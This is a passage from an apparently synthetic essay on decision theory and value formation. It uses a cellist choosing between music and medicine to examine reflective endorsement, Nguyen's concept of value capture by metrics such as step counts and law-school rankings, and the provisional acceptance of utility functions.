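Or she could choose the path that she would approve of after reflecting well. But she would first need to know what reflecting well is, and almost any path could pass this test. She might rank music first after ten years in an orchestra, or medicine first after ten years on hospital wards, and in either case consider those years an excellent preparation for the decision.

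### Accepting only what all reasonable paths share

A more modest proposal is that the agent should accept a comparison only if every reasonable path leads to it. The utility functions at the ends of these paths then form a set, like the set that represents her present preferences.

How much vagueness returns depends on how far apart the paths end. At present, with the seat worth anything from 120 to 200, the cello scores between 71 and 95. If all reasonable paths end between 130 and 190, the cello scores between 74 and 92. Medicine, at 80, is still inside that range, so her actual choice remains open.

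She does gain something. Medicine's score is her percentage chance of finishing the training and getting a hospital post. The range of chances over which she can't rank the careers has narrowed from 71–95% to 74–92%. If her chance were 73%, every path would favour the cello, whereas before she couldn't have ranked the two. But the range has shrunk only from 24 percentage points to 18, so three-quarters of the vagueness remains.

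The range could also grow. If some reasonable paths ended at 100 and others at 250, the cello would score between 65 and 110. Her firm preference for a guaranteed hospital post, which scores 100, would no longer hold on every path. "Reasonable" is vague too. Including one eccentric path may widen the range a lot, while excluding it requires a judgement about values. Averaging the results would again require her to choose weights.

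The proposal is more useful for ruling things out. If no reasonable path ends with the cellist choosing a career to please her parents, she has a good reason to discount that motive now, even if the paths lead to very different conclusions about music.

Even complete agreement among her hypothetical selves wouldn't force her to defer to them. Suppose she learned that every path would end with her indifferent to music. She could conclude that music doesn't really matter to her, or that long reflection dulls people's love of things, and she would have to decide which. She risks little by deferring about a comparison she finds open, but far more if their conclusion would replace something she already cares about deeply.

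### Value capture

People sometimes come to care more about a simple number than about their richer values, without any philosophical argument. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends. She looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps were more important than art or friendship.

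Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone's values are rich, subtle or still developing, and their surroundings present an explicit version, typically simplified or quantified, that comes to dominate their reasoning unaltered. Besides the holiday anecdote, Nguyen relies on a study of American law-school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career, because schools had different missions. After a magazine published the rankings, most applicants seemed to assume that they should attend the highest-ranked school they could. Some sensibly took the rankings into account because employers cared about them, but the sociologists report that a majority appeared to care about the rankings directly. The cellist resembles these applicants because she hasn't worked out what she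 wants, and a ready-made function would let her avoid doing so.

So an agent can care about a formalisation more than its own values without endorsing it. Endorsement also requires a continuing judgement, made in the light of everything the agent cares about, that the number should guide its choices. Consent isn't enough, since Nguyen counts people as captured even when they buy a Fitbit precisely because they want the step count to take over. Enthusiasm isn't enough either, because a captured person can be energetic and free of inner conflict. Nguyen contrasts capture with the controlled use of a proxy. Someone who feels stiff and clumsy after too much time at a laptop might aim for a daily step count, ask after a few months whether it has helped, and choose another target if it hasn't.

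Asking someone doesn't always reveal which of these is happening. Nguyen describes an academic who would sincerely claim to value truth and understanding, but judges every article by its citations and the rank of its journal. Porchlight Books' *Objectivity Laundering* compares hiding behind a metric to what existentialists called bad faith, in which people deceive themselves into thinking they have no choice. The cellist would be doing something similar if she treated 170 as a discovery and forgot that somebody had chosen it.

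An agent can endorse becoming captured, but continued endorsement requires regularly reviewing the metric against its other values, which a captured agent has stopped doing. Suppose a man has failed for years to exercise. He knows that a step counter will come to dominate his thinking about fitness, has considered what he might lose, and still prefers that to another year without exercise. His decision to put it on meets the definition of endorsement, but he can only imagine the change he is endorsing. If he later misses a friend's birthday dinner to finish his steps, he may be doing something his earlier self would never have accepted, and he may no longer notice. He could prevent this by regularly reviewing the step count against his other values, but then he would no longer be captured.

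Nguyen's main objection to capture is that institutions design their metrics for use across large numbers of people, so the metrics fit individuals badly. A person can only accept such a metric whole or reject it. *The Value of Value Capture*, a response to Nguyen, grants that step counts can displace more accurate measures of fitness. A function written for the cellist alone would avoid some of this trouble. But Nguyen also thinks that people need to keep adjusting their values as they live by them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then aimed to climb elegantly, and flourished. If the cellist adopted a function she could never revise, she couldn't make this kind of adjustment, however well the function suited her at first.

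### Partial acceptance

Nguyen accepts some standard targets. He suggests "value federalism", by analogy with a system that makes some laws nationally and others locally. We might share a precise target for vaccination rates but work out for ourselves what we want from exercise or music. A single person could likewise follow a formalisation in only some areas of life.

Accepting a formalisation works best where the goal is already clear. The commenter on *Against utility functions* who asked for a meta-preference accepts the axioms for somebody who runs a betting office, since a bookmaker who wants to make money should make sure nobody can exploit the odds. The cellist could use a utility function to decide which auditions to enter, based on the pay, the quality of the orchestra and the train fare. She can do this without knowing how music compares with medicine, as long as her choice of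 audition doesn't affect anything outside music. The function won't help her decide about an audition that falls on the day of her medical-school interview.

A function may also be reliable only in familiar circumstances. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stations and then branch off to opposite ends of the map. Two functions could both fit everything the cellist thinks about ordinary careers but assign completely different values to a life that lasts a thousand years. She has much more reason to trust a function in the kinds of cases where she has checked it than in others.

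She could also accept a function everywhere, but only until it conflicts with a firm judgement. *Against utility functions* mainly warns about people who think they know their utility function and then say or do bizarre things because of it, and this condition would protect her from that. But she can't just ignore the function whenever it conflicts with her judgement and otherwise go on accepting it.

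An agent is choosing between law (A), slightly better-paid law (A+) and philosophy (B), and her only firm preference is for A+ over A. She adopts a badly written function that scores A at 7.5, B at 7 and A+ at 6.5. If she follows it except where it contradicts her firm preference, she chooses A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A. These choices form a circle, like those of the professor who kept paying the dean. She has to correct the function instead of making exceptions to it. Raising the score of A+ to 7.6 removes both the conflict and the circle, and she can then follow the new version until she finds another mistake.

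Provisional acceptance of this kind gives decision theory some foundation, which is enough for a bookmaker and perhaps for a cellist who has to enrol somewhere by September. At any given time, the agent has numbers to put into the expected-utility formula and a reason to use them, because she has accepted them for the purpose at hand. But the formula has authority only while she accepts those numbers, and her firm judgements can lead her to stop accepting them.

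Accepting 170 for now isn't enough for a theory that needs the whole utility function at the start. An updateless agent's strategy would have to cover even the case where a miserable first season leads the cellist to abandon 170. To compare strategies that allow for such revisions, the agent needs a utility function that can rank the lives they lead to. Provisional acceptance doesn't give the cellist one, because she hasn't decided whether to judge those lives by 170 or by the number that would replace it.
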